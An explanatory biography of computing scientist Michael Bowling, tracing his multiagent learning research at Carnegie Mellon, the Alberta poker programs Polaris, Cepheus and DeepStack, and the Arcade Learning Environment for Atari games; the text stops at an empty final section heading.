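# Michael Bowling: from multiagent learning at Carnegie Mellon to Alberta and Amii

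## Carnegie Mellon and learning among other learners, to 2003

Michael Bowling is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta in Edmonton and a fellow of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), one of Canada's three national AI institutes. He studies how programs can learn from experience, mostly in games. According to Amii's page *Michael Bowling*, he is best known for his work in poker. He also led development of the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets learning programs play Atari 2600 games.

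Bowling earned all three of his degrees at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The University of Alberta's page *Michael Bowling, PhD* lists a bachelor's in mathematics and computer science (1996), and a master's (1999) and doctorate (2003) in computer science. His adviser was Manuela Veloso. XPRIZE's *Manuela M. Veloso* names her as a co-founder and past president of RoboCup, the international robot soccer competition. She chaired the committee for his thesis, *Multiagent Learning in the Presence of Agents with Limitations* (2003). The other members were Avrim Blum, Craig Boutilier of the University of Toronto, and Tuomas Sandholm, who later built poker programs of his own. Herbert Simon, whose work on the limits of human rationality the thesis cites, was originally on the committee but died before Bowling finished.

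Bowling traced the research to his years on Carnegie Mellon's robot soccer teams. His first team, CMUnited '98, was world champion in the small-size league. By 2002, matches in that league were between two teams of five robots, playing with a golf ball on a field 2.8 metres long. Bowling's team, CMDragons, made weighted random choices from a playbook of coordinated plans, called plays. Scoring a goal multiplied a play's weight by four, and conceding one divided it by four. Bowling believed CMDragons was the first RoboCup robot team to change its own behaviour by learning during a game.

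CMDragons won three of its four preliminary matches and went out in the quarter-finals. Its preliminary loss was 2–0 to the reigning champion, Lucky Star of Singapore, which scored both goals in the first half. The team may have adapted by the second half, but Bowling conceded that the difference might equally have been a statistical accident. Simulation gave better evidence that adapting was useful. The team ran each of four attacking plays 750 times against each of three defences, and no play was best against all of them. One play scored in 72.3% of trials against a defender that blocked shots but in only 49.7% against a defender that went for the ball. Against that second defender, a play with a screening robot scored in 66.0%.

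RoboCup opponents mostly kept to fixed behaviour during a match. Most of the thesis concerns the harder case, in which they learn too.

### Why other learners make the problem hard

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). The learner starts without T or R. It looks for a policy (a probability for each action in each state) that maximizes expected long-run reward. Usually, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, for some γ below 1. If T and R stay fixed, a best policy exists, and Q-learning provably finds it given enough exploration, by keeping a running estimate of the long-run value of every action in every state.

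A stochastic game puts several players into this model. The next state depends on what all of them do, and each player has its own reward function. A stochastic game with only one state is a matrix game from ordinary game theory, such as rock-paper-scissors.

When there are other players, an agent's best policy depends on what they do. Game theory therefore usually replaces the idea of a best policy with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Every matrix game has at least one, though it may require players to randomize. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time.

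The learner also has to cope with opponents who change their policies. The rules of a stochastic game stay fixed, but if a player treats its opponents as part of the environment, the same action in the same state will lead to different results over time. The guarantee behind Q-learning assumes that this does not happen. Worse, the opponents may be responding to the learner, so that each improvement it makes leads them to change in ways that make the improvement obsolete.

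In *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2001), Bowling and Veloso proposed two properties that a learner among other learners should have. They called a learner rational if it finds a best response whenever the other players settle on fixed policies, and convergent if its own policy eventually settles, at least against some class of opponents. Bowling mostly asked for convergence in self-play, where every player runs the same algorithm, because he thought it naive to assume that the other players' designers knew less of the research. If all players are rational and their policies all converge, they reach a Nash equilibrium, because each is playing a best response to the others.

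Earlier algorithms had only one of the two properties. Q-learning is rational, but it learns deterministic policies, so it cannot converge in a game whose only equilibrium requires randomizing. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994, learns the equilibrium of a zero-sum game directly. It converges but is not rational, because it keeps playing rock, paper and scissors equally often even against an opponent who almost always plays rock.

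### Win or Learn Fast

Bowling and Veloso's remedy was to vary the speed of learning but not its direction. A player should "learn quickly while losing, slowly while winning". They called this rule WoLF, for "Win or Learn Fast". They reasoned that a player doing unexpectedly well should expect the others to change soon, and so should not commit to beating a strategy they are about to abandon.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar from the second if the coins match and loses a dollar to the second if they differ. Let p and q be the first and second players' probabilities of showing heads. The first player's expected winnings are (2p − 1)(2q − 1), the second's are the negative of that, and the only equilibrium is p = q = ½.

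Suppose that each player continuously adjusts its probability in whichever direction raises its own expected winnings, at a speed proportional to the slope. Write x = p − ½ and y = q − ½ for the distances from equilibrium. With equal fixed learning rates the motion is

dx/dt = 4y, dy/dt = −4x.

The quantity x² + y² never changes under these equations, so the players' strategies circle the equilibrium forever. Satinder Singh, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour had analysed this idealized gradient learning in 2000 and proved that in any two-player, two-action game, either the strategies converge to an equilibrium or the average payoffs converge to those of an equilibrium. Bowling pointed out that convergence of the average payoffs is a weak guarantee, because a player's expected payoff at a given moment can still be very poor.

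Each player now has two learning rates, a low one for when it is winning and a high one for when it is losing. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more than its equilibrium strategy would earn against the same opponent. In matching pennies the equilibrium strategy always earns zero on average, so a player is winning when its expected payoff is positive. The proof relies on a lemma that a player is winning exactly when its strategy is moving away from the equilibrium, which means that players move away slowly and return quickly.

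Start with x = 0 and y positive. The second player shows heads too often, so the first shifts towards heads to exploit this, while the second cuts back on heads. During this quarter-turn the first player is winning and uses the low rate, and the second is losing and uses the high rate. The path is now a quarter of an ellipse, along which (high rate)·x² + (low rate)·y² stays constant, and it meets the next axis at √(low/high) times the starting distance. The roles then swap and the pattern repeats. Four quarter-turns multiply the distance by (low/high)², so if the losing rate is twice the winning rate, one quarter of the distance remains after a full turn. Bowling's proof has the same factor, given as l⁴ per orbit, where l is √(low/high). The following numbers are for a second player who begins at 90% heads.

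| Quarter-turns | First player's heads | Second player's heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 78% | 50% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 50% | 30% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 36% | 50% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 0.10 |

One WoLF player is enough. Against an opponent with a fixed rate, the same two-to-one ratio halves the distance with each turn.

The theorem covers repeated games with two players and two actions each, whether or not they are zero-sum. In most of these games plain gradient learning converges anyway, and WoLF matters only where the strategies would otherwise orbit a single equilibrium at which both players randomize. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and players who know their own payoffs, the opponent's exact probabilities and an equilibrium. Because a player who knew all this would have little need to learn the game, the result is best read as an explanation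 of why the rule works.

Bowling and Veloso built a practical algorithm, WoLF policy hill-climbing, that needs none of this knowledge. It estimates action values as Q-learning does, gradually shifts its policy towards the action with the highest estimated value, and determines whether it is winning by comparing its current policy with the average of its past ones. This version has no convergence proof. In experiments it converged to the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, while the same algorithm with a fixed learning rate was still circling after a million rounds. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the players converged when the losing rate was three times the winning rate, but not when it was twice the winning rate. Bowling suggested that a player's change of strategy takes longer to affect that player in turn when a third player is involved, but left open which games need the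 larger ratio. *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) presented both the theory and the experiments.

### Equilibria among limited agents

An equilibrium requires every player to be able to play its best response. Real agents often cannot, and the thesis uses "limitation" for anything that stops an agent from learning or playing an optimal policy. Some limitations are physical, such as a broken motor or a sensor that cannot distinguish two situations. Others result from the designer's choices. For example, a game with billions of states is too large for a table of probabilities, so the designer gives the learner a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers and accepts that it may not be able to express the best policy.

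Bowling modelled most of these cases by restricting the set of policies an agent can choose from. In a restricted equilibrium, each player uses an allowed policy and no player can gain by switching to another allowed one. For example, if one player in rock-paper-scissors must play paper exactly half the time, the ordinary equilibrium is out of reach, but a restricted one exists. The limited player plays rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth. The free player plays scissors two thirds of the time, paper one third and never rock, and gains an average of one sixth of a point per round. Two WoLF learners found this equilibrium, although the free player had no information about the other's restriction.

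Such an equilibrium need not exist. Rock-paper-scissors has none if both players must always play a single action. The natural fix is to require the restricted set to be convex, meaning that an agent able to play two policies can also play any mix of them. This guarantees an equilibrium in repeated matrix games, but Bowling proved that it does not in stochastic games, using a three-state zero-sum game in which each player must use the same action probabilities in every state. The set of allowed policies is convex, but one player's best response is always a single action, and the other player's best response to that action gives the first player a reason to switch.

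He could still guarantee that equilibria exist if an agent can set its behaviour in each state independently of the others, if nobody's actions affect which state comes next, or if all players share the same reward. These special cases leave out much of what matters in practice, because a formula with few parameters ties an agent's behaviour in one state to its behaviour in others. Equilibria are therefore least assured in the large problems where designers must limit agents to get any learning at all. Bowling and Veloso published this analysis in a journal as *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2004), after Bowling had moved to Alberta.

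It also explains his reservation about AWESOME, a rival algorithm by Vincent Conitzer and Sandholm. In 2003 they proved that it was rational and convergent in self-play for all repeated matrix games, far more than WoLF's theorem covers. But AWESOME falls back on a precomputed equilibrium whenever the opponents keep changing. Bowling objected that it therefore cannot learn the different equilibrium that arises when a player is limited.

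### GraWoLF: a card game and two robots

Bowling still wanted learners that improved even when an equilibrium might not exist. GraWoLF, for "gradient-based WoLF", describes each state and action by a list of features φ and chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(s, a)). It adjusts the weights θ in the direction that raises estimated reward, quickly when losing and slowly when winning. It determines whether it is winning or losing by comparing the current weights with their running average.

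The first test was the card game goofspiel. Each player holds a suit of thirteen cards, and a third suit lies face down as the prizes. As each prize is turned up, both players secretly choose a card to bid. The higher card wins the prize's value in points, and both bid cards are discarded. The full game has about 10¹¹ states, and storing one player's policy as a table would take about 2.5 terabytes. An opponent who knows a player's fixed strategy can bid one card higher every time and win by at least 65 points, whereas the best counter to purely random play wins by only 28 on average. Random play was therefore a reasonable starting point for GraWoLF, which summarized each hand as just five cards, from lowest to highest.

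Two copies of one algorithm break even in a symmetric game, so their scores against each other don't measure progress. Bowling instead froze a policy during training and trained a new challenger for 10,000 games to beat it. Over thirty runs of 40,000 training games each, GraWoLF's policies did better against their challengers than random play or policies trained with only the high or only the low learning rate. The differences were statistically significant with decks of four, eight and thirteen cards. Against a random player, the thirteen-card policy won by 13.7 points on average. The comparison with fixed rates shows that the gain came from changing the learning rate at the right times rather than from a luckier choice of rate.

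The second test, keepout, used the soccer robots. An attacker starts a metre from a circle and has ten seconds to reach it, while a defender starts halfway between the two. The defender always has less ground to cover, so the attacker has to exploit the tenth of a second a robot takes to react to what it sees. The attacker can do this by changing direction suddenly, provided that the defender cannot predict the change.

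The results were mixed. In simulation, after 4,000 trials, defenders trained with WoLF did significantly better against challengers than defenders trained at either fixed rate. Attackers trained with WoLF outperformed only those trained at the fast rate, and a trained attacker did no better than a random one against a trained defender. Bowling then took policies trained for 2,000 trials in simulation and trained them for another 2,000 on the physical robots. Both robots did significantly better than random play, and the attacker visibly faked one way before going the other. This was a single training run, so it shows that the method can work on real machines but gives little evidence of how reliably it does.

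### The problem of being exploited

WoLF's guarantees covered only opponents who settle on a fixed strategy or learn in a similar way. An opponent could instead work out how the learner adapts and lead it into bad choices, leaving it worse off than if it had never learned at all.

The usual protection is a bound on regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action. Martin Zinkevich, whom Bowling thanked in the thesis for many conversations, had just extended gradient learning to games with any number of actions and proved that its average regret goes to zero. The thesis left open whether a WoLF version would have the same guarantee.

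In *Convergence and No-Regret in Multiagent Learning*, Bowling (2004) presented the GIGA-WoLF algorithm. He proved that its average regret is at most zero in the long run, so whatever the opponent does, no single fixed action would have earned more on average. His convergence result was weaker, since he proved it only in a limited setting and relied on experiments for a wider range of games. Bikramjit Banerjee and Jing Peng also wanted to combine no-regret with convergence. They acknowledged that their first algorithm had to recognize when it was playing against copies of itself, and needed all the copies to target the same equilibrium. They designed its successor to work without either assumption.

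## Poker research at the University of Alberta, 2003 to 2017

Bowling led the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group to its best-known results, but he did not found it. Amii's *Skill Trumps Luck* (2017) dates the group to 1996, the year Bowling finished his bachelor's degree. Darse Billings, its co-founder and lead architect according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Darse Billings*, had already written a master's thesis on computer poker. He, Jonathan Schaeffer and Duane Szafron published on the game in the 1990s. The University of Alberta GAMES Group announced in 2003 that the three of them and four colleagues, not including Bowling, had won a Distinguished Paper Award at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence for work on approximating equilibrium play in full-scale poker.

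Bowling was publishing on poker with members of the group by 2005 and took over from Schaeffer as its leader in 2006. The university described him as the group's head in *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*, its announcement that the group had won the first computer poker competition in 2006. McCloskey (2007) still named Schaeffer as leader in *U Alberta Researchers Pit AI Program Against Card Sharks*.

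### Counterfactual regret minimization

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards are dealt face up over the course of the game. In each of four betting rounds, a player can fold, match the opponent's bet or raise. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet and cap the number of raises. Two-player limit hold'em is the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, yet it has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, each a different combination of a player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far.

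Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning players cannot see everything relevant, such as an opponent's cards. A chess program can work out a good move from the current position alone, but in poker the best play depends on what the opponent probably holds, and that depends on how the opponent would have bet each possible hand earlier. Researchers therefore tried to compute a strategy for the entire game before play began. To make this feasible, they grouped similar hands into "buckets" and treated all the hands in a bucket as identical, which produced a smaller game they called an abstraction.

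*Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), by Zinkevich, Michael Johanson, Bowling and Carmelo Piccione, introduced an algorithm that could solve much larger abstractions. Johanson was Bowling's student, and Zinkevich, whose work on regret had informed GIGA-WoLF, was by then also at Alberta.

Minimizing regret over complete strategies is hopeless in poker, because there are too many of them. Even a toy version with six cards and 288 decision points has more than 10⁸⁶. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead keeps a separate regret for each action at each decision point. The program plays against itself, beginning with random choices, and repeats three steps for every decision point:

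1. It calculates u, the player's expected winnings from that point under the current strategies, and u(a), the expected winnings if the player always chose action a there.
2. It adds π × (u(a) − u) to the running regret for action a. Here π is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this point if the player tried to reach it.
3. It sets the player's new action probabilities in proportion to the positive regrets.

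If the running regrets for calling, raising and folding are 3, 1 and −2, then on the next iteration the player calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability. The word "counterfactual" refers to the "if" in the second step. Because π does not depend on the player's own choices, the program still learns how to play in situations that its current strategy avoids.

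Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at its decision points. They also proved that after T iterations, the average regret at each point is at most proportional to 1/√T. Average overall regret therefore goes to zero, although the program never compares complete strategies.

If both players have low average regret, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. If v is the first player's average winnings over all iterations and each player's average regret is below ε, then no fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than v + ε against the second player's average strategy. Because one player's gain is the other's loss, nothing the second player does can hold the first player's average strategy below v − ε. When the two average strategies play each other, the first player therefore earns at least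 v − ε and could earn at most v + ε by switching, a gain of at most 2ε. The second player could also gain at most 2ε by switching.

The argument applies only to the average strategies in two-player zero-sum games. The strategies on individual iterations may keep cycling, as they do in matching pennies.

Zinkevich and colleagues used ten buckets per betting round and solved an abstraction with 1.65 × 10¹² states, about a hundred times more than earlier methods could handle. To save time, they dealt a random sequence of buckets in each iteration and updated only the 18,496 states that could follow from it. Two billion iterations took less than 14 days on four processors. *Solving zero-sum extensive-form games with arbitrary payoff uncertainty models* (2019) credits the general sampling version, Monte Carlo CFR, to Marc Lanctot, who was also a graduate student at Alberta.

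The standard measure of such a strategy is its exploitability, the average amount a perfect opponent could win against it. Poker researchers express this in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each game. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, and professionals consider 50 mbb/g a sizeable margin. The 2007 strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 mbb/g, but only against opponents who used the same buckets. Nobody yet knew how to calculate how much it would lose to a perfect opponent who could tell all the cards apart.

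### Polaris against professionals

Luck makes it hard to test a poker program against people. The University of Alberta Computer Poker Research Group estimated that a limit hold'em player winning 0.05 big blinds per hand (50 mbb/g) would need about 50,000 hands to show with 95% confidence that the result was not luck. The group used a duplicate format for its matches against professionals. Two professionals formed a team and sat in separate rooms, each playing against a copy of the group's program, Polaris. Both rooms used the same deals but with the two hands swapped, so good cards helped each side equally. A side had to finish more than 25 big blinds ahead to win a 500-hand match.

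Polaris played four matches against the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in July 2007. The sides tied the first, Polaris won the second, and the professionals won the last two. With a big blind of $10, the professionals finished $395 ahead overall. In *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship*, the university reported no statistically significant difference in skill.

In the one match it won, Polaris used an aggressive strategy that deliberately departed from equilibrium. Johanson (2016) reports in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that Laak and Eslami found this strategy much harder to play against than the equilibrium strategy, even though that one used a card abstraction four times as large. Like minimax-Q, the equilibrium strategy did not adapt to punish an opponent's mistakes.

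The 2008 version of Polaris had five strategies, one near equilibrium and four aggressive, and switched between them according to how each opponent was playing. It faced seven specialists in limit hold'em, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom other professionals widely regarded as the best in the world at the two-player game. Polaris played six duplicate matches, two online and four in Las Vegas, and won three, lost two and tied one. "We were just shaking our heads," Bowling recalled in *Artificial intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008), because Polaris had been behind with two matches left.

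Johanson called this the first time a computer had beaten expert poker players in a meaningful competition. The raw scores are weak evidence that Polaris was the more skilled player. Its average win across the six matches, about 33 mbb/g, was roughly equal to the standard error of that average, and no single match result was statistically significant.

Johanson later reanalysed the games with a method that he, Bowling, Neil Burch and Szafron had developed. Because the researchers know how Polaris would have played any hand, they can estimate its results over all the cards it might have held, not just those it was dealt. By this measure Polaris outplayed the professionals in all four matches in 2007, three of them with 95% confidence. Johanson had to leave out one 2008 match because a technical error had erased the record of which strategy Polaris used. Polaris outplayed the professionals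 in four of the other five, three of them with 95% confidence. Johanson had helped build Polaris, but the estimates are provably unbiased when the program's strategy is known. They suggest that Polaris was already the stronger side in the 2007 contest it lost.

### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

Polaris's wins against professionals did not show that it was close to perfect play. In 2011 Johanson, Kevin Waugh, Bowling and Zinkevich found a fast way to calculate exploitability in the full game of limit hold'em, without grouping hands into buckets. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) lists the exploitability of the group's programs and how much each lost to Cepheus, their near-perfect successor. Hyperborean was the group's entry in the annual computer poker competition.

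| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Average loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

A perfect opponent could have won 235 mbb/g from the version of Polaris that beat the professionals. Match results did not reliably show how exploitable a program was. Hyperborean 2009, for example, lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did but was far more exploitable than they were.

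Johanson found that finer buckets reduced exploitability so slowly that it would reach 1 mbb/g only once the abstraction was as large as the real game. The group needed to solve the game without buckets, and Oskari Tammelin, an independent programmer in Finland, developed the algorithm that made this possible. He introduced it in *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (2014), where he thanked Bowling for help and advice.

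CFR+ never lets a running regret fall below zero. In the earlier example, folding had a regret of −2, so CFR would not try folding again until it had outperformed the current strategy by a total of more than 2. CFR+ would have recorded zero instead, and the player would start folding again as soon as folding next outperformed the current strategy. CFR+ also updates the whole game on each iteration, without sampling. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (2018), from Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon, reports that CFR+ is at least ten times faster than CFR in many cases. The paper also found that CFR+ does relatively poorly in games where some actions are very bad mistakes, and presented a variant that performed better than CFR+ in every game tested.

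Burch and Johanson wrote the version of CFR+ that solved limit hold'em. Johanson ran it for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days on 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Tammelin also devised the compression that fitted the calculation into 10.9 terabytes of disk space. Bowling led the effort, which had lasted about a decade, and wrote most of the paper. It first appeared in *Science* in January 2015.

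The group used the strategies from the end of the run, because they had worked well in experiments, instead of the averages that the theory of CFR calls for. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) supplied some of the missing theory in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, but Johanson acknowledged that they had only an intuition for why CFR+ was so fast. The result does not depend on that theory, because the group measured the exploitability of the final strategy directly and found it to be 0.986 mbb/g, or 0.000986 big blinds per game.

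Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially" solved because a perfect opponent could still expect a small profit against Cepheus. They imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands, always making the best possible reply to Cepheus. A single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the lifetime total would have a standard deviation of about 39,000. The player's expected profit is about 60,000 big blinds, roughly one and a half standard deviations, which leaves about a 6% chance of finishing behind. Even after a lifetime of perfect play, the player could not conclude with 95% confidence that Cepheus is beatable.

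The solution also settled some old arguments among players. The dealer's advantage is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g, and the dealer should almost never open by just calling. But Cepheus does not win as much as possible from weak players. Visitors to the group's website played it more than 3.5 million times over two years and lost an average of 170 mbb/g. Most did not finish a single 100-game match, so Bowling and colleagues looked separately at people who had played at least 500 games. They ranked these players on half their games and measured them on the other half, to stop lucky streaks from distorting the ranking. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/g.

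In 2012, Bowling and K. Chen also applied the approach outside games, using algorithms based on CFR to make decisions that are robust to uncertainty when there is no apparent opponent. Bowling and colleagues described medical decision support as a potential application.

### DeepStack

In no-limit hold'em, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips, so the game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many for the method behind Cepheus. Programs for no-limit still relied on abstractions with about 10¹⁴ situations, which made them highly exploitable. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) tested several of these programs with a technique that finds a lower bound on exploitability. All could lose more than 3,000 mbb/g, over four times as much as a player who folds every hand.

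Matej Moravčík and Martin Schmid led the work on DeepStack with Bowling, Burch, Johanson and others. Both were on leave from IBM in Prague at the time and later joined DeepMind. DeepStack works out what to do during play, for the current situation only, rather than preparing a complete strategy in advance.

DeepStack keeps two lists. One gives the probability that DeepStack holds each possible hand, given how it has played so far. The other gives the winnings the opponent could expect with each of their possible hands. Each time it must act, DeepStack uses CFR to solve the game from that point on, with the constraint that the opponent cannot expect more than the listed amount with any hand. This keeps the new strategy consistent with DeepStack's earlier play, so the opponent gains nothing from the recalculation. DeepStack then acts, updates both lists and discards the strategy. Earlier programs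 had to round an unusual bet to the nearest one in an abstraction, a weakness that DeepStack avoids.

Early in a hand, too much of the game remains to solve, so the program searches only a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows. In chess, such an estimate can be a single number for each position, but in poker a hand's value depends on which hands both players are likely to hold. The network therefore takes the size of the pot, the shared cards and the probabilities of both players' hands as input, and returns a value for every hand each player could have.

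The researchers used CFR to solve 10 million random situations with four shared cards, then trained a network on the solutions. They used this network to help solve a million situations with three shared cards, and trained a second network on those. They used no records of human games.

Moravčík and colleagues proved that if the network's error is below ε and each calculation runs for T iterations, DeepStack's exploitability is less than k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. In practice, they limited each calculation to folding, calling, two or three bet sizes, and betting everything. This restriction voids the guarantee, but it let each calculation finish in under five seconds on a single graphics card.

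The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack between 7 November and 12 December 2016. Each was supposed to play 3,000 games in four weeks, but only 11 did. Across all 44,852 games, DeepStack won 492 mbb/g, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Against the 11 who finished, the corrected figure was 394. DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. Its estimated lead of 70 mbb/g over the best player was not significant.

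The exploitability test does not depend on how good these opponents were. The technique that had found large weaknesses in earlier programs found none in DeepStack, and lost to it by more than 350 mbb/g. But the technique gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so a better one might still beat DeepStack.

### The claim to be first, and Libratus

Amii announced DeepStack as the first program to beat professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. A month after DeepStack's last game, Libratus, a program by Tuomas Sandholm and his student Noam Brown at Carnegie Mellon, began a match against four professionals in Pittsburgh. It had won by the end of January 2017. *Libratus*, an article in The Gradient, later described Libratus as the first program to beat professionals.

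DeepStack came first, but Libratus faced much stronger opponents. DeepStack played against people who had described themselves as professionals when they registered. Two thirds of them did not finish, and only the top three finishers received prizes, the largest being C$5,000. Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading specialists in the two-player game, who had a prize pool of US$200,000. It won by 147 mbb/g, a result that Brown said had a statistical significance of 99.98%, according to Communications of the ACM. DeepStack's margin was more than three times as large, but Card Player noted that the strength of the human players could explain the difference, so the margins do not show which program was better.

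Moravčík and colleagues pointed out in a note to their paper that Libratus played its match after their study and that it used a similar, independently developed technique, but only near the end of a game. They did not discuss the strength of DeepStack's opponents in the note.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Libratus*, made a narrower claim than The Gradient did, calling their program the first to defeat *top* professionals. In a 2018 paper on CFR variants, their group accepted that DeepStack had beaten "poker professionals". The two claims are compatible, since DeepStack was the first program to beat professionals at the game and Libratus was the first to beat top professionals.

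Libratus was also based partly on Alberta's research. Brown and Sandholm reported in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that they used an improved version of Monte Carlo CFR to compute its early-round strategy in advance.

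## The Atari testbed, Amii and DeepMind's Edmonton office, 2012 to 2023

Bowling's poker programs could play only poker. He also wanted a way to test whether a single program could learn many different tasks, so he started the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), by Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Joel Veness and Bowling, introduced it as free software and was published in a journal the following year.

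### How the testbed works

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. ALE runs the games in an emulator and presents them all to a learning program in the same form. The program receives the screen 60 times per second of play, as a grid of 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours. It can respond with any of 18 actions, combining nine joystick positions with the button pressed or not. The reward is usually the change in the game's score since the previous frame, and an episode ends when the game does. The program has to learn which coloured shapes matter and what the joystick does.

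Bellemare and colleagues wanted test problems that were varied, interesting and independently made. Researchers who design their own tests can easily favour their own methods, whereas Atari's programmers were trying to entertain people. The large number of games also let the team borrow a safeguard from other parts of machine learning, adjusting its methods on five games and then testing them on 50 others drawn at random from a list of suitable titles. One method, which tried to recognize objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the first five games but much worse on the rest, a weakness the team would have missed by testing on only a handful of games.

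The first learners estimated the value of each action with a weighted sum of features the researchers had designed. In 40 of the 55 games, at least one learner beat baselines such as pressing buttons at random or repeating one action throughout. In *Tennis*, the best policy was to avoid losing points by refusing to play.

ALE can also save a game and return to it, so a program can try out moves before committing to one. Search methods that did this beat the learners and the baselines in 49 games. In *Asterix*, the better search method scored 290,700 and the best learner scored 987. The search took about 15 seconds to choose each action, far too slow for real play, but its scores showed how much the learners could improve.

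### DeepMind's Atari learner

DeepMind, an AI company founded in London in 2010, made the testbed famous. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which Bowling did not co-write, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with a neural network that learned directly from the screen.

The network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), took in the last four frames the learner had seen, shrunk and converted to grey. A single frame would not show which way a ball was moving. For each available action the network gave an estimate Q of long-run reward. After an action that earned reward r and led to situation s′, training moved the estimate towards

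r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next actions a′. This is the Q-learning rule, but earlier researchers had found that it could become unstable with neural networks. One problem is that consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network keeps training on one kind of situation. Mnih and colleagues stored the last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them. They also counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1, which let them use the same settings for all games but prevented the learner from telling large rewards from small ones.

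DQN outperformed earlier methods in six of seven games and a human expert in three. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that a later version beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games. It reached over 75% of a professional tester's level in more than half of the games, on a scale where random play counts as zero. In *Breakout*, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so the ball would bounce around behind it. DeepMind developed the learning method, but the Alberta group supplied the games and the earlier scores to beat.

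### What was wrong with the tests

Hundreds of papers soon used ALE, and their results were often hard to compare. Marlos Machado, then at Alberta, led a review with Bellemare, Bowling and others, published as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). They found that some researchers ended a training episode when the player lost a life and others when the game was over. Some adjusted their settings on the same games they reported, or separately for each game. Many reported the best policy found at any point in training, which hid that some learners later got much worse.

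ALE itself also had a flaw. The console had no source of randomness, so a game always began in the same state and the same actions always had the same results. A program could score well by memorizing a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. Some of the researchers behind the review had built a program called the Brute to do just that. It repeated the best sequence it had found so far and occasionally tried a random change. In an earlier comparison it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

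The review's remedy was "sticky actions". On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This ruins a memorized sequence but barely affects a player who watches the screen. If a program holds each choice for four frames, the chance that the choice never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Machado and colleagues compared average scores after 50 million frames of training:

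| Game | Brute, original ALE | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original ALE | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Even in the original ALE, the Brute beat DQN in only two of these five games. Sticky actions severely cut the Brute's scores in all five but left DQN's almost unchanged, so the new rule distinguishes agents that memorize from agents that learn to react.

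Machado and colleagues added sticky actions to a new version of ALE, along with the alternative modes and difficulty levels of the original games. They recommended that researchers end episodes only when the game is over, tune their methods on a few games and test them on the others. They also asked researchers to report the average score over the last 100 training episodes at several fixed points in training, so that a collapse in performance would be visible.

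The review then compared DQN under these rules with a simpler method that Bowling and Machado had developed with Yitao Liang and Erik Talvitie. The simpler method used weighted sums of hand-designed features, as the first ALE learners had. Each method outscored the other in the same number of the 60 games. DQN's main advantage was therefore that it didn't need people to design the features. In exchange, it learned more slowly, and after 10 million frames it was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games.

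### DeepMind comes to Edmonton

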